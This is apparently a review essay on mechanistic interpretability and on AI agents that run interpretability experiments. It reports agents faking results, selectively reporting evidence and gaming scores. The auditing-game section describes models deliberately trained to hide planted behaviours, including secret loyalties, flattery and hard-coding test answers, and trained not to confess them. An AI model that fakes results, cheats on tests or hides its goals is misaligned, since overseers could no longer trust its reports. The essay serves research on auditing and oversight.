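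For the indirect-object task, the researchers tested an algorithm with one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names recur in the same order or the opposite one. They looked for this algorithm in Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million weights. Only models with at least 160 million weights learn the task, yet a flexible map scored 100 per cent on the causal test with untrained models of every size. The theorem doesn't imply this result, because Assumption 5 excludes untrained models. These models can't identify the indirect object, so it is hard to see how the score could be evidence of how a model does so.

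### Restricting the map to linear ones

An obvious response is to forbid complicated maps. A rotation can't store a table of serial numbers, and linear maps gave much more sensible results in the largest Pythia model, where their scores rose roughly as the model learned the task and came close to 100 per cent only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues think this intuitively favours linear maps, but say they can't justify the intuition formally. They also note that a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can learn some of the task by itself.

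Restricting the search to linear maps assumes that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence against this, including findings that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. A circle lies in a plane, which a linear map can pick out, so these examples are not decisive. But if a network stores a variable in a more complex nonlinear form, a linear search will miss it, and the researcher may wrongly reject the correct algorithm.

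Linearity doesn't guarantee a single explanation either. In the XOR network, Méloux and colleagues swapped only whole neurons, which is more restrictive than allowing rotations, and two algorithms still passed.

### Preferring the shorter explanation

Scientists often choose the simplest theory that fits the data, and a program could do the same by counting gates or components. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also ask whether it is reasonable to dismiss an entirely different explanation because it has one more node.

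The two readings of the small circuit each use both neurons in the first hidden layer and one in the second. The reading based on R needs an extra NOT at the end, but swapping the labels 0 and 1 for R removes it. So whether the readings are the same length or one is slightly longer depends on the notation.

Preferring short explanations also assumes that training produces economical mechanisms. GPT-2 small's backup heads are evidence against this, because the shortest explanation of the intact model would omit them.

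Researchers using alignment maps have to weigh simplicity against accuracy. Suppose a linear map scores 90 per cent for one algorithm and a slightly more complex map scores 99 per cent for another. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between them. Interpretability researchers had the same argument about probes, small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations. A powerful probe may learn to compute the variable rather than read it. Researchers proposed several ways to penalise complexity, but Sutter and colleagues say the argument was never settled.

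*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) describes a formal theory, computational mechanics, that does select one explanation. It takes the correct explanation to be the smallest summary of a system's past that is enough to predict its future. Which summary that is depends on what it has to predict. If it only has to predict the XOR network's output, the smallest summary is whether the inputs differ, which is the answer itself and does not show how the network reaches it.

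### Predicting new cases

A map that has memorised answers should fail on cases outside its training data. Sutter and colleagues confirmed this for the indirect-object task. The flexible map scored poorly when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. They conclude that generalisation should be central to this kind of analysis.

Testing on new cases is probably the best of the replies, but it depends on what counts as new. The map that scored perfectly on untrained models was also tested on sentences outside the training set, but those sentences reused the same names. The researcher had to realise that the map might be memorising names. New cases can't help with XOR, which has only four inputs. Every correct algorithm gives the same outputs on all four, so only further interventions could distinguish the two remaining algorithms.

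### Accepting several explanations

It may not matter that several explanations pass the same test. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same observations. Méloux and colleagues suggest that interpretability researchers could likewise judge an explanation by whether it helps them predict or control a network. They attribute the dispute about dormant pathways to the two sides wanting explanations for different purposes.

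Judging explanations by their usefulness works if someone states the purpose and tests the explanation against it. Either reading of the small circuit is enough to predict its output. But someone who wants to disable the circuit by freezing one neuron has to know whether to freeze R or S, and the two readings imply opposite answers. In safety work, the purpose is often to predict what a model will do in situations that nobody can test beforehand. Two explanations that agree on every test so far may predict different behavior in those situations, which would leave a researcher who has accepted both without a prediction.

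### An agent with a perfect score

An AI agent could propose algorithms, train maps, run the swaps and keep whatever scores best. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that strict causal abstraction is all or nothing, which makes partial explanations hard to compare. The agent can improve IIA gradually, but the score can rise because the algorithm is better or because the map is more flexible. An agent free to choose the map could report 100 per cent IIA for a model that has learned nothing.

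Some precautions are easy to automate. The agent's instructions can limit the map's complexity before the search begins, and the agent can repeat each search on an untrained copy of the network. If the copy scores just as well, the score comes from the map rather than from anything the network learned. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers should also disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims. Claims based on activation patching assume, among other things, that the chosen components account for every causal pathway and that the patch doesn't activate a dormant one. An agent could list such assumptions with each result, but someone would still have to check whether they hold.

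These precautions would expose a map that contains the answers, but they would not have distinguished between the two XOR algorithms. Both algorithms also meet the standards of reproducibility and falsifiability that some researchers now want for interpretability claims, according to Barez and colleagues. Anyone can repeat the swaps, and the result of any swap could have contradicted them. Méloux and colleagues knew there was a rival algorithm only because they could check every formula on their list against a network with six hidden neurons. Nobody can list all the possible algorithms for a language model, so an agent that stops at its first perfect score won't know how many other algorithms would have scored the same.

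## How well do AI agents run and read these experiments?

In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan called interpretability a "dream problem" for research agents because researchers can test its claims with interventions. An agent has to run experiments without errors, choose ones that could expose a wrong explanation, and interpret the results. Agents have failed at all three. A failed run usually produces an error message, but an agent that picks an uninformative test or misreads the results of a good one can still finish with a confident explanation.

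The earliest systems made few decisions about the experiment. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI decided which data to collect, then gave a language model texts that activated a neuron and asked it to describe the pattern. In 2024, Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced MAIA, an agent that studies image models. It generates or edits images, checks how a neuron responds and revises its hypothesis. Newer agents test and revise hypotheses about language models in the same way, using patching, steering and SAE features.

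### Six published circuits

In March 2026, Haklay and colleagues published a test of whether an agent explains circuits better when it chooses its own experiments. They used six circuits that people had already explained. Two perform the indirect-object task, one in GPT-2 small and one in Pythia-160M. The other four compare numbers, complete acronyms, recall an object's colour and track which object is in which box. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.1, received a list of each circuit's components, 143 in all, and had to work out what each one does.

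In each round, the agent read the latest results, wrote three to five hypotheses and requested new experiments. It could patch a component, see where an attention head attended, or use the logit lens, which turns an activation partway through the network into word probabilities as if the network ended there. Each analysis took 4.5 rounds on average. Claude then sorted each circuit's components into groups that seemed to do the same job.

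Many of the experiments were sensible. The agent tested whether a head in the indirect-object circuit responds only to sentences about giving by writing the prompt "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to". It also replaced the people with a company and its client to test whether the head depends on people's names.

For comparison, the same model explained the components in a single pass, using results a program had already collected. The program ran the same tools on ten prompts and picked the replacement prompts for patching at random. GPT-5 then had to match every explanation to one of the published descriptions of that circuit. Explanations from both versions often matched the right description, but the agent had no consistent advantage over the single pass. The forced choice also inflates the scores. The number-comparing circuit has only two groups of components, so random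 matches would be right about half the time.

### What the model already knew

Agreement with experts is good evidence only if the experts are right and the agent doesn't already know what they wrote. Haklay and colleagues found problems with both conditions.

An earlier study had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then checked 150 examples of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent. The head may behave more regularly on indirect-object sentences, but then the label describes only its behaviour on those sentences. Grading the agent against the published label could therefore penalise it for a more accurate explanation.

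The other problem was that the models remembered some published results. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude what it knew about the indirect-object circuit, it listed the heads by layer and number and explained their functions without running any experiments. GPT-5, the judge, also remembered parts of the published analysis. Claude's recall would have been easy to miss, because during the experiments it never mentioned recognising the task, mostly avoided the published terms, and still got some of the heads wrong. For the box-tracking circuit, Claude did not claim to know the published work, but it guessed an algorithm much like the published one from the task alone.

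To find out how much Claude relied on its memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the experimental results before Claude saw them:

noisy result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result.

Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its attention to "Mary" and 0.1 to "John", and the shuffle exchanges the two. With α at 0.5, both names get 0.45. With α at 0.7, "Mary" gets 0.31 and "John" gets 0.59, so the wrong name has the larger weight. If Claude were only reciting from memory, the noise would make little difference.

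Accuracy barely changed until α passed 0.7, then fell sharply for both the agent and the single pass, so Claude was using the results at least in part. It is less clear why it did so well at an α of 0.6 or 0.7. It may have relied on its memory, or it may have compared many prompts, since random shuffles would scatter the false attention over different words while some attention stayed on "Mary" every time.

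### Swapping heads

Haklay and colleagues also devised a score that doesn't use published explanations. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should leave the model's predictions almost unchanged, a property the researchers call swap-invariance. They exchanged the weights that determine where each head attends, then separately those that determine what it writes, and measured how much the model's predictions changed each time. The distance between the two heads is the average of these two changes over 40 prompts.

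A good grouping puts heads close to others in their own group and far from the rest. The silhouette score measures this for each head:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the average distance to heads in its own group and b the average distance to heads in the nearest other group. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, s is 0.5. A score near 1 means that the groups are well separated, and a negative score means that the head would fit better elsewhere. The table gives average scores for five of the six circuits.

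| Circuit | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent | Single pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object (GPT-2 small) | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect object (Pythia-160M) | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The agent's groups were better than random ones but usually worse than the experts', and again the agent did not clearly beat the single pass. Results varied a lot between attempts. On the acronym circuit, the best of the agent's fifteen groupings scored 0.30, well above the experts' 0.16, although a score picked this way will include some luck.

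A program can calculate this score for any set of attention heads, so the score is useful for choosing among an agent's attempts. But it measures only the grouping, so an agent that correctly grouped three heads and then misdescribed all three would not score any lower. It is also unclear what to conclude when the experts' own groups score 0.02, as they did for coloured objects. The experts may have grouped the heads badly, or heads with the same function may not be interchangeable in that model.

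### Do the experiments improve the explanation?

One way to rule out memory is to use circuits that nobody has written about. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) used 84 small networks that other researchers had built from short programs and then retrained to have more natural weights. Each of the 163 components carries out a known step of its program, so each has a correct answer. One program calculates what share of the letters so far are "x", so for "c, x, a" it outputs 0, 1/2 and 1/3. In that network, one component detects each "x" and a later attention head calculates the running share.

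Khan and colleagues' agent, HyVE, sees examples of inputs and outputs but no description of the task. It observes a component, forms a hypothesis about what the component does, then writes and runs code for an intervention to test it. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent tries again, up to three times in total. At the end it assigns each component one of five roles, describes what the component does and infers the task of the whole network. Two AI judges scored the descriptions and the inferred tasks, and the lower score counted.

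| Model running the agent | Correct roles | Quality of descriptions | Correct tasks | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 46% | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 58% | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 59% | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 67% | 25% | 25% | 62% |

An agent that gave every component the most common role would be right 44 per cent of the time, so the scores for assigning roles are less impressive than they look. Writing the descriptions is a harder test, and the best model got only 59 per cent of the available marks.

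Causal tests did help. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage and kept the agent's initial hypothesis, the share of correct tasks fell from 83 to 69 per cent for Gemini and from 75 to 65 per cent for Claude. The drop was much smaller for GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-Coder. These results are compatible with Haklay and colleagues' result, because the single pass in that study also had patching data. Together, the studies suggest that causal evidence improves explanations, but they don't suggest that agents gain much from choosing which evidence to collect.

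A third study, *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), reports large gains from repeated testing. A model first wrote one description of each SAE feature from the texts that activated it most. An agent then tested the description on new texts, half that should activate the feature and half that shouldn't, and revised it up to four times. When the candidate descriptions were compared on seven measures, a revised one ranked first for 79 per cent of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.

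But the original was competing against four revisions, so if all five were equally good and their order were random, a revision would come top 80 per cent of the time. With GPT-4o mini, the original came top for 37 per cent of features, well above the 20 per cent expected by chance. These win rates therefore don't show that revising helped. Some revisions still look like improvements. For one feature, the original description mentioned expressions of knowledge about technology but missed that the texts were in informal French. All four revisions included the informal French.

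In another comparison, the agent did no better than Delphi, a simpler, standard program that labels features without running new experiments. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in *Automating Interpretability with Agents*, compared descriptions of 27 features written by Delphi, the agent, and human experts who could test prompts and steer the model. The scores depended largely on how well another model could use a description to predict which texts and words activate the feature. Delphi averaged 83.8 per cent, the agent 81.6, and the human experts 67.6.

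Parkhamchuk and Payne take this as weak evidence that many SAE features have no clean description for any method to find. Another possibility is that the scoring penalises careful descriptions. For one feature, the human experts wrote that it activates on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". The scoring model predicted 59 per cent of the texts correctly from this description and 97.5 per cent from Delphi's shorter one, "The phrase 'so far'". Another human description was accurate when people tested it by hand but scored below chance, which is hard to attribute to the feature.

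### Running the experiments

Agents still make many ordinary programming mistakes. In Khan and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed. The agents mixed up the dimensions of arrays, misused library functions, or miscounted token positions because they didn't account for the extra token that marks the start of each text. Haklay and colleagues' agent avoided most of these errors because it chose from ready-made tools, which a separate program ran.

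Goodfire found that its agents worked much better in an interactive notebook, where a model stays loaded between experiments. An agent that writes separate scripts may wait several minutes for a model to load, hit a trivial error and have to load it again. Even with a notebook, an agent that couldn't get past a problem sometimes faked a result. When one agent couldn't download a dataset, it offered to draw a figure with the trend it expected to see.

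*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes the most ambitious of these systems, also called Mechanist. The system has separate agents for proposing hypotheses, running experiments, checking the results and deciding what to revise. It also has working code for 32 interpretability methods, with notes on how each tends to go wrong. To test it, the team chose 16 recent papers and gave the system only the claim from each. Three human experts then scored the data, design, execution and analysis of each attempt.

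Mechanist scored between 83 and 92 per cent on these four aspects, about 9 to 13 per cent above Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent. AI Scientist, an earlier autonomous research system, did much worse, mainly because it used up its budget dealing with missing software and unusual file layouts. Two AI judges ranked the three systems in the same order, but with smaller gaps. The team that built Mechanist also ran the comparison, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. Still, much of these systems' reliability seems to have come from good tools and instructions, which people can supply.

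Agents also make experiments more expensive. Parkhamchuk and Payne paid between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The SAE they used has about 16,000 features and covers only one layer of a model with 2 billion weights. Describing all of those features at that rate would cost roughly $6,000 to $27,000.

### Choosing what to test

An experiment can run perfectly and still not test the hypothesis. Khan and colleagues rated a sample of their agent's test plans from 0 to 2, where 2 meant that the plan tested the whole claim. Plans from GPT-5.4 averaged 1.71, Gemini 1.41, Claude 1.24 and Qwen3-Coder 0.71. Hypotheses from the three stronger models almost always followed from what the agent had observed, so they were rarely the problem.

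One of the weaker plans concerned a network that flags words like "free" and "offer" as spam. The agent proposed that a component does this by combining information from earlier words. It planned to replace the component's activation, ablate one neuron and see whether the network performed worse. It probably would, but that would also happen if the component processed each word separately, as it actually does. To test the claim, the agent should have changed the earlier words and kept the current one the same.

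Agents left to choose their own method may not run any causal tests. Khan and colleagues gave Claude Code 31 of the circuits without telling it what steps to follow. It intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In 12 others it only observed the activations, and in the remaining four it guessed the task from the examples without loading the network. It still identified as many tasks correctly as HyVE did with the same underlying model, but it was less accurate about the components. Interventions were available in every case and took little compute, so the compute required had little to do with why the agent skipped them. An agent that can guess the answer has little reason to run interventions unless its instructions require them or someone checks that it ran them.

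The score an agent is trying to improve also affects what it tests. Parkhamchuk and Payne gave their agent a steering tool because about 15 per cent of the features they examined are better described by their effect on the next word than by the text that activates them. The agent rarely used it, since steering didn't improve its score. On one feature, it tested four theories in five rounds, then reworded its description 45 times without running another experiment, trying to gain 2 per cent. A simple script beat both the agent and Delphi by trying several styles of description and keeping the one with the highest score.

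Agents sometimes replace a difficult method with a more familiar one. One of the 16 claims called for a particular method of finding a steering direction, but Claude Code used a simpler one based on the difference between two sets of activations. It also steered at only one strength, while Mechanist first tried several strengths on separate data. When an agent fails to reproduce a claim after making such a substitution, the substitute method may be the reason.

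### Reading the results

In *SAEScientist-Bench*, published in September 2026, ten agents searched for SAE features that match given concepts, such as Portuguese text, job adverts or descriptions of symptoms. Each of the 20 tasks used a dictionary of 131,072 features from Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion weights. An agent could write up to 64 texts at a time and see which features they activated, or measure features it had in mind. When it was ready, it submitted one feature. The researchers then used texts the agent had never seen to compare this feature with one that experts had chosen.

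Claude Opus 5 handled one of these searches, for a feature that represents cats, very well. It found a candidate with an activation of 32.92 on sentences about cats, then tested it on words that contain the letters "cat" but don't refer to cats. The candidate's activation was 44.00 on "Copycat killer" and 24.54 on "Catalytic converter", so it was responding to the spelling. Opus 5 rejected it and submitted the experts' feature instead.

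The same model did badly on Portuguese. It wrote a sentence about going to the bakery in Portuguese, Spanish and English, which is a good way to separate the language from the subject. It then submitted a feature that had responded more strongly to the English version than to the Portuguese, with activations of 3.81 on Portuguese, 1.19 on Spanish and 4.50 on English. Steering with this feature produced no Portuguese at all. Kimi K3 used similar sentences and picked the same feature as the experts, which had activations of 26.33 on Portuguese, 1.80 on Spanish and 0 on English.

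GLM-5.2 made a similar mistake when looking for a feature that represents symptoms. Its candidate activated at 70.25 on a medical history that contained no symptoms. The agent called this activation negligible in its report, but the feature was responding to the format of clinical documents.

The agent designed a useful control in all three searches, but in two of them it failed at what looks like the easiest part, comparing a few numbers. A program could catch an error like the one with Portuguese by rejecting any feature that is more active on a control than on the target. The mistake with symptoms is harder to catch automatically, because someone first has to decide that a medical history without symptoms should count as a control.

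More exploration didn't reliably lead to better choices. Kimi K3 had the highest overall score after testing about 32 features and writing 39 texts per search. Gemini 3.8 Flash tested twice as many features with twice as many texts but came sixth. Claude Sonnet 5 came third after testing fewer than 14 features, although it often overlooked the experts' feature when it appeared in the search results.

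Agents also confuse correlation with causation, even when they have the tools to tell them apart. Khan and colleagues ran HyVE on ten components that Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, uses or appears to use when adding three numbers. Some of the components look important through the logit lens, but intervening on them has almost no effect. Human raters judged eight of Claude Sonnet 4.6's ten descriptions correct and the other two partly correct. GPT-5.4 got six right and one wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro got only one right and seven wrong, often because it treated the logit lens as proof that a component matters. It did poorly here even though it had written the best descriptions of the small artificial networks.

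Goodfire's agents also misinterpreted results when writing them up. Some emphasised the one input in a hundred that gave a positive result. Repeating the experiment on that input would not reveal this selective reporting.

### The steering gap

*SAEScientist-Bench* measures selectivity by how reliably a feature is more active on texts about the concept than on other texts. If you pick one of each at random, and p is the chance that the feature is more active on the right one, the score is

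selectivity = 100 × (2p − 1),

with a minimum of 0. Kimi K3 had the best score, 92.91, compared with 98.92 for the experts' features. These correspond to a p of about 96 and 99 per cent.

For steering, a judge rates how strongly each reply expresses the concept, from 0 to 4. The score is the average gain over the better of two baselines, an unsteered model and a random direction, as a percentage of the 4-point maximum. The best agent, Grok 4.6, scored 31.47, a gain of about 1.3 points, while the experts' features scored 57.75, a gain of about 2.3 points.

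The search tool only measured activations, so the agents had to choose a feature without first steering with it. Some of the experts' features, including the one for cats, came from public presets designed for steering. The gap therefore shows that a selective feature may be a poor one for steering, but it is weaker evidence that agents are worse at causal experiments than at observation. An agent with a steering tool could try 20 features on a few prompts and keep the best, since each test takes little compute.

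The steering scores also depend on the judge, GPT-4o, which rated every reply twice. It can presumably recognise Portuguese easily, but whether a reply has moved towards "clinical symptoms" is harder to judge. The score also ignores damage to the rest of the reply. For the concept of real estate, Kimi K3 chose a broad feature that two other agents had rejected. The feature steered more strongly, but the share of replies that broke down into repetition or nonsense rose from 32.5 to 52.5 per cent. The judge recorded these failures separately, so they didn't lower the score.

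### Newer models

Most of these results come from models that are no longer the strongest available. *SAEScientist-Bench* partly supports Goodfire's expectation that better models will have fewer of these faults, since agents built on models with higher general ability tended to score higher (a rank correlation of 0.8). But Claude Opus 5, one of the newest models in the comparison, still misread the Portuguese results. It averaged 65.4 overall, compared with 62.6 for Opus 4.8, a difference smaller than the run-to-run variation in Opus 4.8's scores.

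The studies also differ too much to show a trend. They use different tasks, tools and judges, and none gave the same tasks to models released in different years. A newer model might have far fewer coding failures and still choose weak tests. It might also have memorized more published circuits, which would raise its score on the older evaluations without making it better at research.

### Questions without a given target

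In nearly all of these tests, the agent is told what to explain. Haklay and colleagues supplied the components, *SAEScientist-Bench* supplied the concept, and the 16 papers supplied the claim. Agents that had to develop a research question into a paper, as in Kirgis and colleagues' study, did much worse, though their work was not limited to interpretability.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system starts from a vaguer request, such as one for features related to explosives. It compares a model's activations on groups of prompts and picks features that separate them. Subtracting one such feature from a small Gemma model made it stop refusing a request it should have refused, while it still refused an unrelated one. The test used a handful of prompts and 50 times the usual strength, so it doesn't show how the model refuses under ordinary conditions. An AI judge also screens the initial candidates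 and discards between 96 and 99.8 per cent of them.

Mechanist comes closest to open-ended research. Asked to design DNA that codes for proteins with more alpha helices (spiral sections), it found a relevant SAE feature in Evo 2 and steered with it. The predicted share of helices rose from 43.8 to 56.6 per cent over 900 sequences, while steering with a random feature left it at 43.2. The goal gave Mechanist a number to improve, but it also found that stronger steering produced fewer valid genes and chose a strength below the level where this happened. The predictions come from another model, so laboratory tests would have to confirm them.

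Its study of belief had no such number. Given a prompt in which James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, a model should answer "New Jersey" when asked where the final is and "Los Angeles" when asked what James believes. In Pythia-1B, Mechanist set one attention head to zero, and accuracy on questions about belief fell from 86 to 34 per cent. Setting a few other heads to zero cut accuracy on questions about reality from 78 to 21 per cent and raised accuracy on questions about belief to 100 per cent. Setting random heads to zero changed accuracy little.

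Wang, Fang and colleagues conclude that the model has separate heads for its own beliefs and for other people's, and they found similar heads in a second family of models. But the prompt contains the answer to the question about James, so a head that copies places from the prompt could produce the same pattern. The other heads might recall stored facts, and without them the model would repeat whatever the prompt mentioned, which would explain the 100 per cent. One way to separate these explanations is to replace James with a misprinted sign and ask what the sign says. If removing the first head harmed those answers just as much, calling it a belief head would be misleading.

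## Can the interpretation itself be made cheap to check?

A program can score a claim about what an attention head does if somebody already knows the answer, if the claim predicts something measurable, or if it helps with a task that has its own score. Researchers have built tests of all three kinds, although no program can examine the head that Mechanist found in Pythia-1B and decide whether it deserves the name "belief head". Most of these tests take a lot of work to set up and very little to run, so they suit automation if they measure the right thing.

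### Networks built from programs

The surest way to know the correct circuit is to specify it before building the network. In 2023, Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind released Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Each variable in the program then has a known place in the network, so a script can score a proposed circuit against the correct one. If the correct circuit has 10 connections and an agent proposes 12, of which 9 are right, the proposal's precision is 9/12, or 75 per cent, and its recall is 9/10, or 90 per cent.

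But in compiled networks, each variable has its own directions in the activations, whereas trained networks often use the same directions for several kinds of information. InterpBench, which Gupta and colleagues introduced in 2024, contains networks trained to respond to activation swaps as the program would. The training also penalises components outside the intended circuit for affecting the output. The resulting weights are more natural than compiled ones, and the researchers still know the mechanism, as in the 84 networks that Khan and colleagues used.

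The same training removes much of what makes ordinary networks hard to explain. A network trained to keep every unneeded component idle probably has nothing like GPT-2 small's backup heads. Khan and colleagues' results suggest that scores on the artificial networks may not carry over to ordinary ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro described the artificial networks best but did much worse than the other models on Llama-3-8B, although that test covered only ten components.

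MIB, a 2025 benchmark from Mueller and colleagues, mostly tests methods on ordinary language models. It scores how well they find circuits or locate where a model stores a variable, such as the carried digit in addition. Attribution methods were among the best at finding circuits, while SAE features were no better than plain neurons at locating variables. Because nobody built these models from a program, MIB has to rely on faithfulness scores and activation swaps, and rival explanations can pass both.

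Published explanations make unreliable answer keys, even when they come from careful work on small networks. Barez and colleagues give the example of networks trained on group operations, which are rules for combining things like rotations. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues explained the learned algorithm with representation theory, a branch of algebra. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed one based on cosets, the equal parts into which a group divides. Wu and colleagues then showed in 2025 that both were incomplete and gave a broader account that includes them. A program that graded new explanations against the 2023 one would have given the better ones lower scores.

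### Predictions

An interpretation of an ordinary network can be checked without an answer key if it predicts something a program can measure. Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 describe neurons in GPT-2 XL, then predict from each description how active the neuron would be on each word of a text. They compared these predictions with the real activations. Only a little over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. Even a perfect match would show only when the neuron is active, and later layers might use that activity for something the description leaves out.

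Predicting the effect of an intervention nobody has run is a stricter test. If a head copies names, swapping "Anna" for "Clara" in the source sentence should change the model's prediction, while swapping "hammer" for "spoon" should not. Ahmad and colleagues' straight lines for counterweights did fairly well on a quantitative test of this kind. Checking each prediction takes about as much work as running a patch. But two explanations that predict the same effects will get the same score, as the two XOR algorithms did, so somebody still has to find an intervention for which they predict different effects.

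*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIVE, a system that automates a version of this test by editing the prompt instead of the activations. CHIVE collects 30 responses from a model to each of many thousands of prompts. An investigating model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, picks out unexpected behaviour and runs 5 to 15 experiments to find the cause. Each experiment changes the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

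In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain code containing a function called randomNum, with parameters called max and min. Gemma claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 9. The function actually multiplies a random fraction by 10, rounds down and adds 2, so it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters a and b, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30. The explanation was that Gemma relied on the parameter names instead of following the arithmetic.

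An investigation like this costs about $1 to $2. Karvonen and colleagues then turn the experiments into claims that another model can judge, such as "renaming the parameters would change the answer". They count a claim as true if the edit changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. They leave out the cases in between. The false claims are plausible because the investigator chose to test each one.

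This design separates results from interpretations. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the investigator's explanations to be partly wrong and don't use them as correct answers. They can still rely on the measured effect of each edit, whoever proposed it. However, the test covers only behaviour. The claim that Gemma relies on parameter names predicts its answers well, but it doesn't identify any component, and many different circuits could produce this behaviour.

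A prediction score also depends on the predictor. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour, then had other models use the explanations to predict the effects of edits. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. A researcher testing the explanations only with a weak predictor would have concluded that the training worked.

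### Hidden behaviours

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden flaw and ask investigators who don't know about the flaw to find it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game in 2025 with a model that had learned to exploit the scoring system used in training, and three of four human teams discovered its objective. People can't play the same game again once they know the answer. Later that year, Bricken and colleagues, also at Anthropic, replaced the teams with AI agents, which can start afresh any number of times.

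One model is too few to compare methods, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made 56. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, flattery, and cheating on programming tests by writing the expected answers into the code. They planted each behaviour in two ways and, for each, used two ways of training the model not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model until the agent had written 25,000 tokens, then listed ten guesses. The agent succeeded if an AI judge decided that any of the guesses described the planted behaviour. It audited each model 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 audits per set, which would be impractical with human teams.

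| Tools given to the agent, besides ordinary chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many attempts to make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many replies with forced opening words | 51.6% |
| Summaries of earlier automated tests | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools don't use the network's internals. In each, a helper model writes a varied set of inputs, runs them all and returns the results. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat. In two-thirds of the audits where text completion was available, the agent never tried it.

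Tools that use the network's internals helped mainly with the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confessing. On these, the average success rate with five such tools was 46.9 per cent, compared with 40.2 per cent for chat alone. On models with the stronger training against confessing, internal tools made the agent slightly less successful on average. In one of the better cases for internal tools, the hidden behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. The agent found it in 1 of 16 audits by chatting and in 8 of 16 with SAE features, which pointed it towards government and regulation. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 by forcing the model's opening words, with a helper to choose them.

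Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. For the model that cheated on programming tests, SAE features pointed to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for the cheating. Steering models towards honesty did harm because they often confessed to faults they didn't have, which the agent then pursued. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that choosing the right hypothesis from many possibilities is hard, even though checking one against the evidence is easy.

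The scoring is also too lenient for real audits, since an agent that makes nine false accusations and one correct one passes. Because all 56 models have a planted behaviour, the benchmark can't measure how often an agent would accuse a harmless model, or whether its report of finding nothing would be correct. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers who find nothing state how much of the network they searched, for example by reporting no deceptive circuit among the 10 per cent of connections with the highest attribution scores.

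### How the behaviour got there

Average success in AuditBench ranged from 51.3 per cent on the easiest group of models to 22.2 per cent on the hardest, although all the groups contained the same 14 behaviours. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how much the training method matters. They made 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They adjusted the training so that the models they compared showed the quirk about equally often.

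One of their tests used activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracles revealed the quirk 41.1 per cent of the time. Szablewski and colleagues then distilled the quirks into new models by training those models on the original models' replies. The new models showed the quirks as often as the original models did, but the oracles revealed them only 16.3 per cent of the time, and 5.6 per cent when the original model had learned its quirk from pairs of better and worse replies.

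One possible reason is that researchers usually plant behaviours with artificial text, which leaves an obvious trace in the network. A distilled model learns only from its teacher's ordinary replies. Flaws that arise by accident in a large company's training may leave even less of a trace, although models with about a billion weights that favour Italian food are a weak guide to that. The best results also came from comparing a model's activations with those of a copy from before it learned the quirk, which an auditor of a real system may not have.

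An agent that does well in an auditing game has shown that it can find flaws like the ones the researchers planted, if they were planted the same way. It can do this without understanding anything about the network, since the best approach in AuditBench was to sample a lot of text.

### Comparing with a behavioural baseline

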